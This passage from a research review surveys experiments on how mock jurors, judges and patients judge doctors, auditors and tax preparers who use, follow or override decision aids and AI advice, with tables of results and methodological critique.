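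A second experiment from November 2025 used similar advertisements with 1,030 American adults. Reis, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, found that people considered doctors who used AI less warm and less competent than doctors who didn't. They were also less willing to book an appointment with them, and would pay less and wait less time for one. The doctor's age, sex and race made little difference to these reactions. Participants under 45 reacted more strongly than older ones on most of the measures, the opposite of what one would expect if the dislike came from unfamiliarity with technology. But the researchers had not planned that comparison and say it needs confirmation.

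The comparison doctors in this second experiment advertised that they *never* use AI. Some participants may have seen that as a virtue, so approval of refusing AI could explain part of the gap. The earlier experiment doesn't have this problem because its comparison advertisement did not mention AI. Both experiments are also limited by their use of advertisements, which contain few facts, and a doctor who chooses to mention AI in one may seem to be using it as a selling point.

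Trust in a doctor also depends on what the computer does. For *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) asked 489 people in Germany, mostly in their twenties, to imagine four visits to an eye doctor. In one version, the AI system only highlighted features in images of the retina. In another, it also suggested a diagnosis, which the doctor reviewed. On a seven-point scale, average trust in the doctor's decisions was 5.28 without AI, 5.37 when the system highlighted features, and 5.00 when it suggested a diagnosis. Only the drop to 5.00 was significant.

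Many participants wrote that they feared doctors would rely too heavily on the system, and some wanted the doctor to reach a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Schaffernak and colleagues tested this order in a second experiment with 570 people. When the doctor looked at the images and the AI's output together, trust was 0.64 points lower for a suggested diagnosis than for highlighting. When the doctor judged the images first, the gap shrank to 0.18 and was no longer significant. Patients may therefore object less to the computer itself than to the possibility that it is replacing the doctor's judgment. That would also explain why asking a colleague did no harm in the 2013 experiment, if people assume that doctors question advice from colleagues but accept it from computers.

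Other evidence is more favourable to doctors who use aids. Nurek and Kostopoulou cite work by Palmeira and Spassova in which people preferred an expert who used a decision aid to an expert or an aid alone. Before learning what the illness was, only 6% of participants in Nurek and Kostopoulou's own experiment thought doctors should never use programs like the one in the story. In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, most focus group participants said their opinion of their doctor would not change if the doctor used AI, and some said they would think more highly of a doctor who kept up with new technology.

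This may be because the focus groups were discussing doctors they knew. One participant said AI would make no difference because their opinion was based on personal interaction. The people who read advertisements or imagined a visit to a new clinic had no such relationship. Saying that AI wouldn't affect your opinion is also easier than noticing when it has. The randomised experiments are better evidence of whether it does, and they suggest a real but small loss of esteem, mostly for doctors the patient doesn't know.

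Thinking less of a doctor is also different from blaming the doctor for an injury. When a doctor used an aid, the students in Pezzo's study thought less of a correct decision but were more forgiving of a wrong one. A juror could believe that good doctors don't need computers and still excuse a doctor whose computer was wrong.

### An appendicitis trial on DVD

Many doctors feared that using a diagnostic aid would make them more likely to lose a malpractice suit. In *The Influence of a Physician's Use of a Diagnostic Decision Aid*, Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2008) tested whether they were right, using a filmed malpractice trial. The doctor in the film had to decide whether to operate on a patient with possible appendicitis.

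The aid was the Alvarado score, which gives points for symptoms, examination findings and blood test results, up to a total of 10. Half the versions described a patient whose symptoms would have scored 7, which makes appendicitis probable. In the other half the symptoms would have scored only 4, which does not support the diagnosis. The doctor either made the decision that fitted the symptoms or did the opposite:

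| Patient's symptoms | Doctor's decision | If the doctor used the score |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 7, appendicitis probable | Operated | Followed the aid |
| Score of 7, appendicitis probable | Did not operate | Overrode the aid |
| Score of 4, appendicitis unlikely | Did not operate | Followed the aid |
| Score of 4, appendicitis unlikely | Operated | Overrode the aid |

Each of these four situations had two films, one in which the doctor used the score and one in which he didn't. The patient suffered the same bad outcome in all eight.

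This design separates blame for overriding the aid from blame for bad medicine, which most comparisons between following and overriding don't do. A doctor who overrides a good aid is often also practising bad medicine, since the aid recommends what the symptoms call for, and jurors might blame that doctor just as much if no aid had been involved. In the film, each doctor who overrode the score had a counterpart who made the same decision about the same patient without it, so any difference in blame between the two is due to the score.

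Jurors were more likely to side with the doctor when his decision fitted the symptoms, but whether he had used the score made no difference to the verdict. When a patient had many symptoms of appendicitis, jurors were more likely to find a breach if the doctor failed to operate than if he operated. Rejecting a score that indicated surgery did not make that finding more likely, and following the score did not make it less likely.

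Arkes and colleagues had reported a different result in a 2006 conference abstract about the same trial. They wrote that jurors were significantly more likely to find a breach in one situation, when the patient had a high score and the doctor had used the aid but ignored its recommendation. They advised doctors who use an aid to heed it. The published article reports no such effect on the verdict and concludes that using an aid did not make an adverse verdict more likely.

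The article is later and fuller than the 2006 abstract, so its result is the one to rely on. The abstract reported that jurors were more likely to find against a doctor who overrode an aid, but its authors did not repeat that result. The original finding also depended on a three-way interaction, in which the aid mattered only for a certain combination of symptoms and decision. The 655 usable replies were split among eight versions of the film, so about 80 people saw each one, which is not many for detecting an effect of that kind.

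The two accounts do agree about punishment. The 249 jurors who found a breach (38% of those who replied) then rated on a ten-point scale how much punishment the doctor deserved. They were harsher towards doctors who had used the score and overridden it than towards those who had followed it. According to the abstract, this was true whether or not the score had favoured an operation.

This finding is less secure than one about the whole sample, because Arkes and colleagues assigned the films at random but could not randomize which jurors found a breach. Someone who blames a doctor for making the decision that fitted the symptoms may be stricter than someone who blames a doctor for doing the opposite. Differences in punishment within this group may therefore reflect differences between the jurors as well as between the doctors. This probably doesn't explain the result. If only the stricter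 jurors condemned the doctors who followed the score, those doctors should, if anything, have been punished more harshly. However, there were only about 31 people per film (249 across eight films).

Arkes and colleagues measured how punitive the jurors felt, not how much money they would have awarded, so it is also unclear what the extra punishment would amount to in a courtroom. American jurors who find a doctor liable usually decide how much the patient should receive, and that sum is supposed to compensate for the injury. Jurors who are angry with the doctor might award more than they otherwise would.

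### How much the film adds

The verdicts in the filmed trial are hard to reconcile with Pezzo's finding that following an aid reduces fault. Part of the reason may be that the verdicts were yes-or-no. Many people could rate fault slightly lower without any of them changing their verdict, so a yes-or-no question will miss some effects that a scale picks up. The punishment ratings, which did use a scale, show a pattern closer to Pezzo's.

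The kind of aid may also matter. The Alvarado score adds up findings that the doctor already has, so it gave little new information to jurors who knew the patient's symptoms and could judge for themselves whether an operation made sense. Pezzo's readers were told about a program that was more accurate than doctors. Experiments on auditors have found that jurors take an aid's reliability into account. An AI system that detects something on a scan that jurors can't assess differs even more from the Alvarado score.

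The film format may also help explain the absence of an effect on the verdict. In a written case of a few paragraphs, the computer is one of perhaps ten facts, and readers may guess that it is there for a reason. In a trial, it is one of a great many details, and jurors have to keep track of the medical evidence while they watch people speak and form an impression of the doctor. A detail that changes people's minds in a written case may therefore have little influence in a trial. Since a detail that still matters in a film is more likely to matter in court, the film's result is a reason for some caution about the size of effects in written cases. It doesn't prove that those effects would vanish, because the film differed from Pezzo's cases in its aid, participants and questions as well as its realism.

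The viewers of the filmed trial were not selected the way jurors are, however. Arkes and colleagues posted 1,000 DVDs and received 655 usable replies, a good response for a task that involves watching a trial. But the people who completed it were probably more conscientious than average, or more interested in medicine or the law. Real jurors have to attend, and lawyers can remove some of those with strong opinions.

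The third who didn't reply matter most for the overall proportion who found a breach. The 38% figure is too high if people who resent doctors were especially keen to reply, and too low if busy people who would have been harsh didn't reply. The comparison between doctors who used the score and doctors who didn't is more reliable. People received a film at random, so the groups remain comparable as long as the film did not affect whether they replied. It could have done so if, for example, viewers gave up on a version they found especially irritating, but there is no particular reason to think that a mention of the Alvarado score would have made anyone stop watching.

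## Jurors and judges on auditors and tax preparers who used decision aids

An auditor examines a company's financial statements and gives an opinion on whether they present its finances fairly. Investors rely on that opinion, so they may sue the auditor for negligence if they lose money when a fraud the auditor missed comes to light.

Much as in a malpractice case, the court must decide whether the auditor met a standard of care, called *due professional care*. Auditors give investors reasonable assurance, not a guarantee. A patient may see the doctor using a computer, but investors normally know nothing about how the auditor tested the accounts. According to *The Effects of the Internal Control Opinion* (2020), an experiment on audit software, they usually find out only through litigation, when the audit is already known to have failed and the auditor describes the tests as part of the defence.

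### The firm's own aid as a yardstick

American accounting firms faced a wave of lawsuits in the decade before 1993. Some responded by giving their auditors more decision aids, so that staff would follow a common standard that the firm expected it could defend in court. Jennings, Kneer and Reckers (1993), in *The Significance of Audit Decision Aids and Precase Jurists' Attitudes*, pointed out that this could backfire, because an investor's lawyer could show that an auditor had departed from the firm's own written standard.

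They tested the idea on 82 American judges from courts of general jurisdiction, which hear most kinds of lawsuit. The judges did rely on the firm's internal guidance when evaluating the injured party's claims.

A firm's guidance is some evidence of what competent auditors consider necessary, but it does not set the legal standard of care. A firm might ask more of its staff than most careful auditors would think necessary, so an auditor who fell short of the guidance could still have been careful enough. A judge with no training in accounting may have little other evidence to rely on, apart from the experts each side has hired.

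In analytical procedures, auditors compare a company's figures with what one would expect, for instance from the previous year's results. Anderson, Jennings and colleagues (1995), in *The effect of using diagnostic decision aids for analytical procedures*, studied an aid that helped auditors diagnose the cause of a discrepancy. They predicted that if judges treated the aid as a standard of proper conduct, they would find a firm less liable when it used the aid fully, and more liable when it used the aid incompletely, than when it had no aid.

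Only the second prediction held. Judges assessed more liability when the firm had an aid but did not make full use of it, and full use did not reduce the firm's liability when the aid failed to isolate the error in the accounts.

A firm may still be better off with a decision aid, because these judgments measure blame after harm has occurred, and an aid may also prevent harm. Suppose a firm without an aid misses ten frauds, is found liable for 40% of them, and so loses four cases. If an aid halves the number of missed frauds, the firm could be found liable for 60% of the remaining five and still lose only three. Being judged against the aid is a serious problem only for a firm whose aid catches little or whose staff often leave it unfinished.

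Using an aid incompletely also differs from overriding it, since an auditor who skips half the steps may never have received any advice to reject. In the closest medical case, from experiments by Pezzo and colleagues, students did not penalize a doctor who had a diagnostic aid but didn't consult it. The judges may have been stricter because the accounting firm had adopted the aid as its own method, so leaving it unfinished looked like a breach of the firm's rules, whereas nobody had told the doctor to use his. But the judges and students also differed in profession, legal training and generation, and any of these might explain the result.

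Later research makes the yardstick idea more plausible because it shows that the standard jurors apply to auditors changes easily. Kadous (2000), in *The effects of audit quality and consequence severity on juror evaluations*, found that it can change with the consequences of the audit failure, which the auditor could not have known at the time. In the four experiments in Maksymov and Nelson (2017), *Malleable Standards of Care Required by Jurors When Assessing Auditor Negligence*, jurors returned fewer negligence verdicts when the auditor had tested a larger sample of the client's records, but their verdicts also depended on whether they set their standard before or after learning what the auditor had done. Jurors who form their standard during the trial could easily take part of it from the firm's own manual.

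### Reliable and unreliable aids

The judges in the 1995 experiment gave no credit for following an aid that turned out to be wrong, but jurors sometimes do. In *The Effects of Decision-Aid Use and Reliability on Jurors' Evaluations of Auditor Liability*, Lowe, Reckers and Whitecotton (2002) presented actual jurors with a hypothetical audit lawsuit. They varied the aid's reliability and whether the auditor had no aid, had one but didn't use it, overrode its recommendation, or relied on an incorrect recommendation.

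Jurors held an auditor who overrode a highly reliable decision aid more responsible than one who had no aid. They held an auditor who relied on the aid less responsible, even though it had been wrong. When the aid was unreliable, the auditor's use of it made almost no difference.

Working out what each auditor had reason to believe shows why an aid's reliability should matter. In an invented example, 20 of 100 clients are committing fraud. One aid correctly classifies 90% of the honest clients and 90% of the dishonest ones, while another correctly classifies only 55% of each. The same method applies to any aid.

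| | Chance of fraud before the aid's advice | After a warning | After an all-clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Aid that is right 90% of the time** | 20% | 69% | 3% |
| **Aid that is right 55% of the time** | 20% | 23% | 17% |

The better aid warns about 18 of the 20 fraudulent clients and 8 of the 80 honest ones, so 18 of its 26 warnings are correct. An auditor who dismisses a warning is therefore ignoring a probable fraud, while one who accepts an all-clear has very little reason for suspicion. The worse aid warns about 11 fraudulent clients and 36 honest ones. An auditor who uses it knows little more about which clients are fraudulent than an auditor with no aid, and jurors in the experiment judged the two about equally.

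Pezzo's participants blamed a doctor about as much for overriding a correct aid as for having no aid, as one would expect if observers split the blame between the professional and the computer. Lowe and colleagues' jurors blamed overriding more than having no aid, which fits better with the idea that observers treat the aid's answer as evidence about the case. The result for unreliable aids also fits that idea better. If observers were splitting the blame, they should have put some of it on an unreliable aid that gave bad advice, but relying on one did not reduce the auditor's blame.

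Jurors may still split some of the blame between the auditor and the aid. When the aid is unreliable, they might put all the blame on the auditor because they think the auditor should never have trusted it. That reasoning less easily explains why they hold auditors more responsible for overriding a reliable aid.

It is less clear why jurors gave auditors credit for relying on an aid when judges had not. Legal training could be part of the reason, because a judge knows that the auditor remains responsible for the opinion whatever tools the firm provides. The aids also differed. Lowe and colleagues' jurors were lenient only towards an auditor whose aid was highly reliable, and a judge who has just read that an aid failed to isolate an error may not consider it reliable. Practising auditors seem to expect some protection from following an aid, since the 118 practitioners in *The effects of control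 risk and litigation risk on decision aid reliance* (Gomaa, Hunton and Rose, 2008) relied more on an aid when the risk of litigation was high.

### Tax preparers

A similar experiment on tax preparation produced the same pattern, with one important exception. 226 qualified jurors considered a hypothetical negligence suit against a tax practitioner over a faulty return. They found the practitioner less liable for following the aid's recommendation than for overriding it, whether or not the aid was reliable.

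Jurors may think of tax as a matter of applying rules, which computers do well, so even a computer with a poor record seems more reliable than a person's hunch. Judging whether a company's managers are lying is less mechanical. The difference could also come from the experiments themselves. Showing that reliability doesn't matter requires ruling out a difference between two differences, which takes many more participants than detecting a simple effect, and 226 jurors spread over several versions of a case are not many. The tax result is therefore good evidence that following and overriding affect liability, but weaker evidence that jurors ignore reliability.

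In the tax experiment, jurors were more likely to award damages against a large firm than a small one, but the size of the firm's fee made no significant difference. Large firms are also the most able to build their own aids, so the yardstick problem would tend to affect the same firms that jurors are more likely to award damages against.

### AI that does part of the audit

In all these older experiments, an aid makes a recommendation and a person decides what to do with it. Most recent research on auditing instead compares AI that takes over part of the work with human auditors who do that part themselves.

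*Audit data analytics* is software that can check all of a client's transactions, where auditors would traditionally have tested a sample. It often flags many irregular transactions, or exceptions, and someone has to choose which to follow up. Olvera, Kipp and colleagues (2020) varied whether AI or the human audit team made that choice in an experiment reported in *Audit Data Analytics and Jurors' Assessment of Auditor Negligence*. Jurors assessed higher negligence when AI made the choice. Their assessments were highest when, in addition, the profession had no standard for using analytics, so the auditor could not point to an accepted practice.

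Olvera and colleagues attribute this to algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust an algorithm more than a person who does the same job. They also found that jurors in the AI version thought the auditor had done more to cause the loss and could more easily have foreseen it, and that these opinions statistically accounted for the extra blame. Jurors may have seen the auditor as more of a cause, even though a machine did the task, because they blamed the decision to delegate it.

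*The Effects of the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Task Complexity*, presented at an accounting conference in 2022, reports the same tendency in verdicts. Jurors were more likely to find negligence when AI performed an audit procedure than when human auditors did, especially if the task was complex. Its data support the explanation that jurors considered the AI approach less trustworthy. One weakness of AI the researchers had in mind was its difficulty with non-standard language that depends on context. AI models have become far better at this since 2022, but jurors' opinions of them may not have changed as quickly.

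Japanese evidence is more mixed. *The effects of AI use and the diversity of frauds* (Taguchi, 2021) describes a 2018 experiment in which people held auditors more responsible for a failed audit if the auditors had used AI, apparently because they blamed them for choosing to use it. Taguchi then ran a new experiment in which 188 accountants, nearly all of them certified, acted as jurors. They judged an auditor who had missed a fraud at a company that went bankrupt. The company had either invented sales to fictitious customers or used absurdly optimistic forecasts to avoid writing down its assets. The accountants rated the auditor's responsibility from 0 to 100.

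| | Audit without AI | Audit with AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Invented sales** | 71.4 | 77.6 |
| **Optimistic forecasts** | 80.7 | 82.0 |

The average rating was 79.4 with AI and 75.6 without, a difference that chance could easily produce. Taguchi nevertheless concludes that AI may make auditors more responsible, based on an indirect effect. Accountants who read about AI agreed more strongly that the auditor alone is always fully responsible for a failed audit, and those who agreed with that gave higher ratings. This is a reasonable hypothesis about how AI might increase blame, but it doesn't show that AI increased blame overall. The second experiment also did not support the explanation from the first. Among participants who read about AI, agreeing that auditors are responsible for choosing it did not predict a higher rating after controlling for their other answers.

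Taguchi's participants were accountants, who are not typical jurors, and they were an unusual group even among accountants, because only about 3% of the 5,838 invited by email took part. Accountants may know better than lay people that an auditor can't pass responsibility to a tool. Lay people can assign some of the blame to the tool at first, but in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), mock jurors often shifted that share to the user or the victim once they learned that an AI system cannot be held legally responsible.

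### Technology that lowers blame

Jurors do not always hold new technology against an auditor. In *The Effects of the Internal Control Opinion*, 800 jury-eligible Americans read a trial transcript about Rapid Shipping, a fictional company that had misstated its revenue. A pension fund that had invested in the company sued the auditor. The auditor had either tested a sample of the company's shipping transactions or used analytics software to test them all. It had also given either a clean or an adverse opinion on the company's internal controls, which are its safeguards against error and fraud. An adverse opinion is a public warning that those safeguards have a serious weakness.

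Whether the auditor used the software or sampling had no overall effect on jurors' negligence ratings. When the opinion on controls was clean, jurors rated the auditor about 6 points more negligent, on a 100-point scale, for sampling than for using the software. When the opinion was adverse, they rated the auditor about 5 points more negligent for using the software. *The Effects of the Internal Control Opinion* treats only the first difference as real, but the two are nearly the same size, and the first reached significance on a one-tailed test, which is easier to pass than the usual two-tailed test. The study is modest evidence that software protects auditors.

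Jurors saw the software in this case as extra care and the AI in Olvera and colleagues' experiment as a shortcut, perhaps because the software did more checking than people could have done, while the AI did something people could also do. An earlier study by Ballou, Grenier and Reffett fits this explanation. Jurors in that study viewed testing every transaction as favorably as testing a sample, but viewed predictive modelling less favorably, and there the computer's contribution is closer to a judgment.

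Jurors may also value a machine for having no stake in the outcome. Auditors are supposed to be independent of the companies that pay them, and a firm that seems too close to its client looks bad in court. Libby and Witz (2024), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the effect of independence conflicts*, ran two experiments that varied whether AI or a human auditor performed the audit procedures and whether the firm had been careful to appear independent. An apparent conflict of interest influenced jurors' judgments of liability significantly less when AI had performed the procedures. Jurors seem to have trusted the audit more in that case because they thought the AI would be objective even if the auditors were not.

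In *Artificial Intelligence in Auditing*, a later summary for the profession, Libby and Witz suggest that this could ease firms' old dilemma of keeping good relations with clients while appearing unbiased. The finding applies to firms with an apparent conflict of interest and does not show that AI lowers liability in general. It also concerns only whether firms appear unbiased. Auditors still decide how to act on the AI's results, and a firm that wants to please its client can be lenient at that stage.

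Technology can draw jurors' attention away from the auditor even when it belongs to the client. *Shifting Human/Technology Agency and Auditor Legal Liability* (Kipp, Mauldin and Snow, 2020) reports an experiment that varied whether people or an autonomous system processed the client's transactions, and how much evidence the auditor collected about them. When people processed the transactions, the amount of evidence affected how much jurors thought the auditor had caused the failure. When the system processed them, the amount of evidence had no effect, and jurors' judgments depended instead on how optimistic they were about technology. Collecting evidence is the auditor's job in both cases, so jurors who ignore how much the auditor collected are no longer judging whether the auditor took due care.

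### Blame for using AI and blame for overriding it

These AI experiments measure blame for using AI, and none includes an auditor who rejects a warning from it. The nearest comparison in Lowe and colleagues' 2002 experiment is between an auditor who relied on an incorrect aid and one who had no aid. Jurors in that experiment were more lenient towards the auditor with the aid, but Olvera and colleagues' jurors were harsher when AI had made the choice.

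The most likely reason is that the older aid advised auditors, who still made the decision, whereas the AI replaced them in part of their work. Similarly, the German participants who imagined visits to an eye doctor minded a suggested diagnosis less if the doctor had examined the images first. Reliability probably matters too. Lowe and colleagues' jurors gave credit only for relying on an aid they knew to be highly reliable, and people who distrust AI may not assume that it is.

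In a single case, jurors might blame a firm both for letting AI select the exceptions and for its auditor's decision to dismiss one of them. The firm can avoid the first criticism by not using AI, but once it does use AI, it can avoid the second only by following up the exceptions the AI selects. The best evidence for the second kind of blame is still the 2002 experiment and the one on tax preparers. If overriding an aid looks bad because the aid is reliable, jurors should be harder on an auditor who overrides a very accurate AI system than they were on those who overrode the aids in the 2002 experiment.

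A warning can increase blame even if it doesn't come from a computer. In a 2010 experiment by Reffett, described in *The Effects of the Internal Control Opinion*, jurors found auditors who had identified a fraud risk and investigated it without success more negligent than auditors who had never noticed the risk. It made no difference whether the investigation was limited or extensive. When Reffett showed participants both kinds of auditor, they preferred the one who had investigated, so the first group would probably not have defended its harshness on reflection. Real jurors, however, see only one auditor and don't make this comparison.

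Warnings that the auditor passes on to investors reduce the auditor's blame instead. Jurors blamed Rapid Shipping's auditor less after it issued an adverse opinion on the company's controls, and they put more of the blame on the managers and on the pension fund that had invested anyway. Analytics software mostly produces warnings that stay in the auditor's files. It can list every transaction that breaks a client's rules, but auditors may have time to examine only some of them. If the fraud is among those they didn't examine, the investors' lawyers will have a record that the software flagged it.

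## Survey experiments on AI treatment advice in the United States and Germany

Lowe and colleagues' jurors were harder on an auditor who overrode a reliable aid than on one who was misled by it. Tobia and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in how people judge a doctor who receives advice from an AI system. In March 2020 they surveyed a nationally representative sample of American adults, using dosage scenarios from Price and colleagues, who had used them to argue that doctors were safest giving standard care. Price and colleagues wrote the scenarios without knowing about the experiment, and Tobia and colleagues changed them little, which left Tobia and colleagues little room to slant them towards the result they expected.

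In the story, a woman has ovarian cancer and her doctor must choose the dose of a chemotherapy drug. Her file includes a recommendation from Oncology-AI, a system that has all the relevant regulatory approvals and is routinely used at the hospital. The standard dose is 900 milligrams every three weeks. The system recommends that dose in half the versions and 4,500 milligrams, five times as much, in the other half. The doctor either follows or overrides the advice, and the treatment harms the patient. Each participant read one version and rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision in similar circumstances, with higher ratings meaning less blame.

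A doctor who overrides the AI gives a nonstandard dose if the AI recommended the standard one, and the standard dose if it recommended a nonstandard one. Any two versions therefore differ in whether the doctor followed the AI, whether the patient received standard care, or both.

### Four models of lay judgment

Tobia and colleagues described four ways in which jurors might judge these doctors. Each one predicts a different pattern of ratings:

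| AI recommended | Doctor's response | Dose given | "Follow the AI" | "Follow standard care" | "Follow both" | "Discretionary" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Followed | Standard | High | High | Highest | Same |
| Nonstandard | Followed | Nonstandard | High | Low | Middle | Same |
| Nonstandard | Overrode | Standard | Low | High | Middle | Same |
| Standard | Overrode | Nonstandard | Low | Low | Lowest | Same |

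The "follow standard care" model matches Price and colleagues' reading of current law. The "follow the AI" model resembles what Froomkin and colleagues expected once machines outperformed doctors. Under the "discretionary" model, jurors leave the choice to the doctor, so neither the AI's advice nor standard practice affects their ratings. Tobia and colleagues predicted that both would affect jurors' ratings, but their model doesn't specify which matters more when the two conflict, as they do in the middle two rows.

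The average ratings fitted the prediction. Here they are arranged by the dose the patient received:

| | Followed the AI | Overrode the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Gave the standard dose** | 5.77 | 4.55 |
| **Gave a nonstandard dose** | 5.09 | 3.87 |

In both rows, where the dose is the same and only the AI's advice differs, doctors who followed the AI scored 1.22 points higher than those who did not. In both columns, doctors who gave the standard dose scored 0.68 points higher than those who gave a nonstandard one. These differences are calculated from the published means; Tobia and colleagues do not report them. The differences suggest that participants gave the doctor separate credit for following the AI and for providing standard care, and added the two together.

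Tobia and colleagues analysed the same numbers by what the AI had recommended. When the AI recommended the standard dose, the doctor who followed it scored 1.90 points more than the one who overrode it. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, the gap was only 0.54. This is a statistical *interaction*, because the effect of following the advice depended on the recommendation. Following the advice added 1.22 points in both cases, so the interaction does not show that jurors care less about the AI's advice when it is unusual. The gaps differed because giving standard care added 0.68 points, both for the doctor who followed a standard recommendation and for the one who overrode a nonstandard recommendation.

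Brauer and Judd (2000) show in *Defining Variables in Relationship to Other Variables* that this kind of ambiguity is common in psychology. In one of their examples, Dutch participants read about the behaviour of either a Dutch or a Turkish person. They seemed to remember what fitted the stereotype of the Turkish person and what contradicted the stereotype of the Dutch person. A simpler description is that they remembered stereotypically Turkish behaviour better, whichever person they read about. "Follow" and "override" are ambiguous in the same way as "fitted" and "contradicted", because what a doctor does by overriding depends on what the AI advised. Describing the doctors by the dose they gave removes the interaction and leaves a main effect of standard care.

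The results for the middle two versions contradict Price and colleagues' legal prediction most directly. Participants rated giving a nonstandard dose on the AI's advice as more reasonable (5.09) than giving the standard dose against its advice (4.55), although a judge might dismiss a case against a doctor who gave the standard dose.

### What the 2020 ratings leave open

The 1.22-point gap between following and overriding could reflect credit for following, blame for overriding, or some of each. Tobia and colleagues could not separate these because they did not include a doctor who gave the same dose without any AI. They say a hospital therefore can't use their results to determine whether introducing such a system would raise or lower its doctors' liability. The older experiments did include an unaided professional, but their results differed. Pezzo's participants gave credit for following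 and no extra blame for overriding, while the jurors who judged auditors gave both credit for following and extra blame for overriding.

As in most of these experiments, the AI was also wrong whenever the doctor followed it, so the gap reflects the AI's accuracy as well as whether the doctor followed it. Tobia and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring, because other research has found that people turn against algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. Their participants still gave the two highest ratings to doctors who had followed an algorithm's mistaken advice.

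A more technical worry is that exclusions may have fallen unevenly across the groups. Of the 2,060 people who completed the survey, Tobia and colleagues excluded 693 for failing comprehension checks and 11 for other reasons, such as taking it twice, under rules they had announced in advance. The remaining groups ranged from 401 people, who read about the doctor who followed standard advice, to 284, who read about the doctor who overrode nonstandard advice. If about 515 people began in each group, the exclusions removed roughly a fifth of the largest and nearly half of the smallest.

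Excluding a larger share of participants from some versions than from others weakens the random assignment. The people who remain in a confusing version may be more careful readers than those who remain in an easy one, and careful readers may judge doctors differently. Tobia and colleagues reply that the results hold when they include everybody. This is a good answer because the full sample does not have this problem. Including people who misread the story should also have made the differences between versions smaller, but the effect still appeared.

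Averages can also hide disagreement. If some jurors cared only about the AI's advice and others only about standard care, the averages would look much as they would if everyone weighed both. Tobia and colleagues reject this possibility because the ratings for each doctor had a single peak, but two camps would produce two peaks only if they were far apart. If the camps were equally large and the ratings in each formed a bell curve with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.5 points, a second peak would appear only if the camps' averages differed by more than 3 points, half the length of the scale. Participants' own explanations are better evidence. When asked how much each consideration had mattered, 77% rated both at or above the midpoint.

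Tobia and colleagues also asked whether *most* physicians would have made the same decision, and the answers followed the same pattern. The finding therefore doesn't depend on whether a court defines the standard of care by what is reasonable or by what is customary. From this finding, they also predicted that if people judge what is reasonable partly by what they think is common, the advantage of following AI should grow as more doctors use it.

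### A smaller effect in the American replication

Buvat, Herrmann and colleagues discussed the experiment in *Irène Buvat and Ken Herrmann Talk with Alexander Stremitzer, Kevin Tobia* (2021). Herrmann, a professor of nuclear medicine, concluded that a doctor who doesn't follow the AI is "screwed", which he found completely counterintuitive after years of training and experience. Buvat, a medical physicist, asked whether Europeans would give the same answers. Stremitzer thought they might not, and suspected that Europe's reliance on professional judges would matter more than its culture. Tobia said it was an open question whether medical experts see AI as lay people do.

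Tacconelli and colleagues, a team that includes all three of the original researchers, took up these questions in 2023 and 2024. They repeated the experiment with American adults and extended it to German adults and to physicians at four German university hospitals. After exclusions, their analysis covered 1,202 Americans, 1,358 German adults and 248 physicians. The last two rows of this table are again calculations from the published means:

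| | US adults, 2020 | US adults, replication | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard dose, followed the AI** | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| **Nonstandard dose, followed the AI** | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| **Standard dose, overrode the AI** | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| **Nonstandard dose, overrode the AI** | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| **Effect of following the AI** | 1.22 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
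| **Effect of giving standard care** | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.33 |

The published article gives one of the physicians' means as 60.07, which is impossible on a seven-point scale. The confidence intervals elsewhere in the article imply that it should be about 6.07.

Tacconelli and colleagues describe the American result as a replication, and the pattern did replicate. The four doctors ranked in the same order, and the two effects were again almost perfectly additive. But the effect of following the AI was about a third of its earlier size, and the effect of standard care was less than half. Both samples had more than a thousand people, so chance is very unlikely to explain the drop in the effect of following the AI.

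Americans in the replication were considerably more tolerant than those in 2020 of doctors who overrode the AI. The average rating of these doctors rose from 4.21 to about 4.89, while the average for doctors who followed the AI fell only slightly, from 5.43 to about 5.31.

Public opinion of AI may have changed in the meantime. By 2023 many more people had used AI systems and seen them make mistakes, so a doctor who overrode one may have looked less reckless. But this explanation alone doesn't account for the smaller effect of standard care. It also conflicts with the prediction that following AI would look better as AI became more common.

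The replication also changed the survey. In 2020, participants rated whether a reasonable physician could have made the decision. Participants in the replication imagined being jurors in the patient's lawsuit and rated their agreement with a statement about what *other* reasonably careful practitioners could have done. These instructions may remind people that more than one decision can be reasonable, which would raise the lowest ratings most. People also tend to agree with statements researchers give them, which would have a similar effect on low ratings.

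The two teams recruited participants through different companies, Lucid in 2020 and Cint for the replication. Careless participants could shrink an effect. Those who answer at random pull average ratings toward 4, the midpoint of the scale, so the rise in the lowest rating from 3.87 to 4.74 can't be due to them, though it could be due to careless participants who agree with everything.

The wording, instructions, recruitment and date all changed at once, so nobody can say how much each contributed. To separate them, researchers could give some of a new sample the 2020 questions and the rest the later ones. Until someone does, the later figure is probably the better guide to what jurors would think, because the instructions are closer to what a judge would tell them. However, Tacconelli and colleagues excluded nearly half of the 2,291 Americans who took part, for failing attention checks or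 not finishing the survey. Adjusting for demographics and attitudes to AI did not change their conclusions, but no adjustment can fully make up for losing so many people.

### When two ratings count as equivalent

According to Tacconelli and colleagues, observers judge following and overriding as equally reasonable when the AI recommends nonstandard care. The lack of a significant difference can't establish this, since an experiment may be too small to detect one. They therefore used an equivalence test, as Tobia and colleagues had done. As the textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* explains, researchers first decide on the smallest difference that would matter. One test then checks whether the data rule out a difference that large in one direction, and another checks the opposite direction. If both succeed, the researchers call the two averages equivalent.

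Both teams set the equivalence limit at half a standard deviation, or about 0.89 points in the 2020 experiment. In that experiment, the doctor who followed nonstandard advice scored 0.54 points higher than the one who overrode it, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.31 to 0.77. The ratings counted as equivalent because the whole interval is below 0.89, but they were also significantly different because it is entirely above zero. These results are compatible, since observers preferred the doctor who followed the AI, but probably by less than 0.89 points. The textbook chapter works through a similar example.

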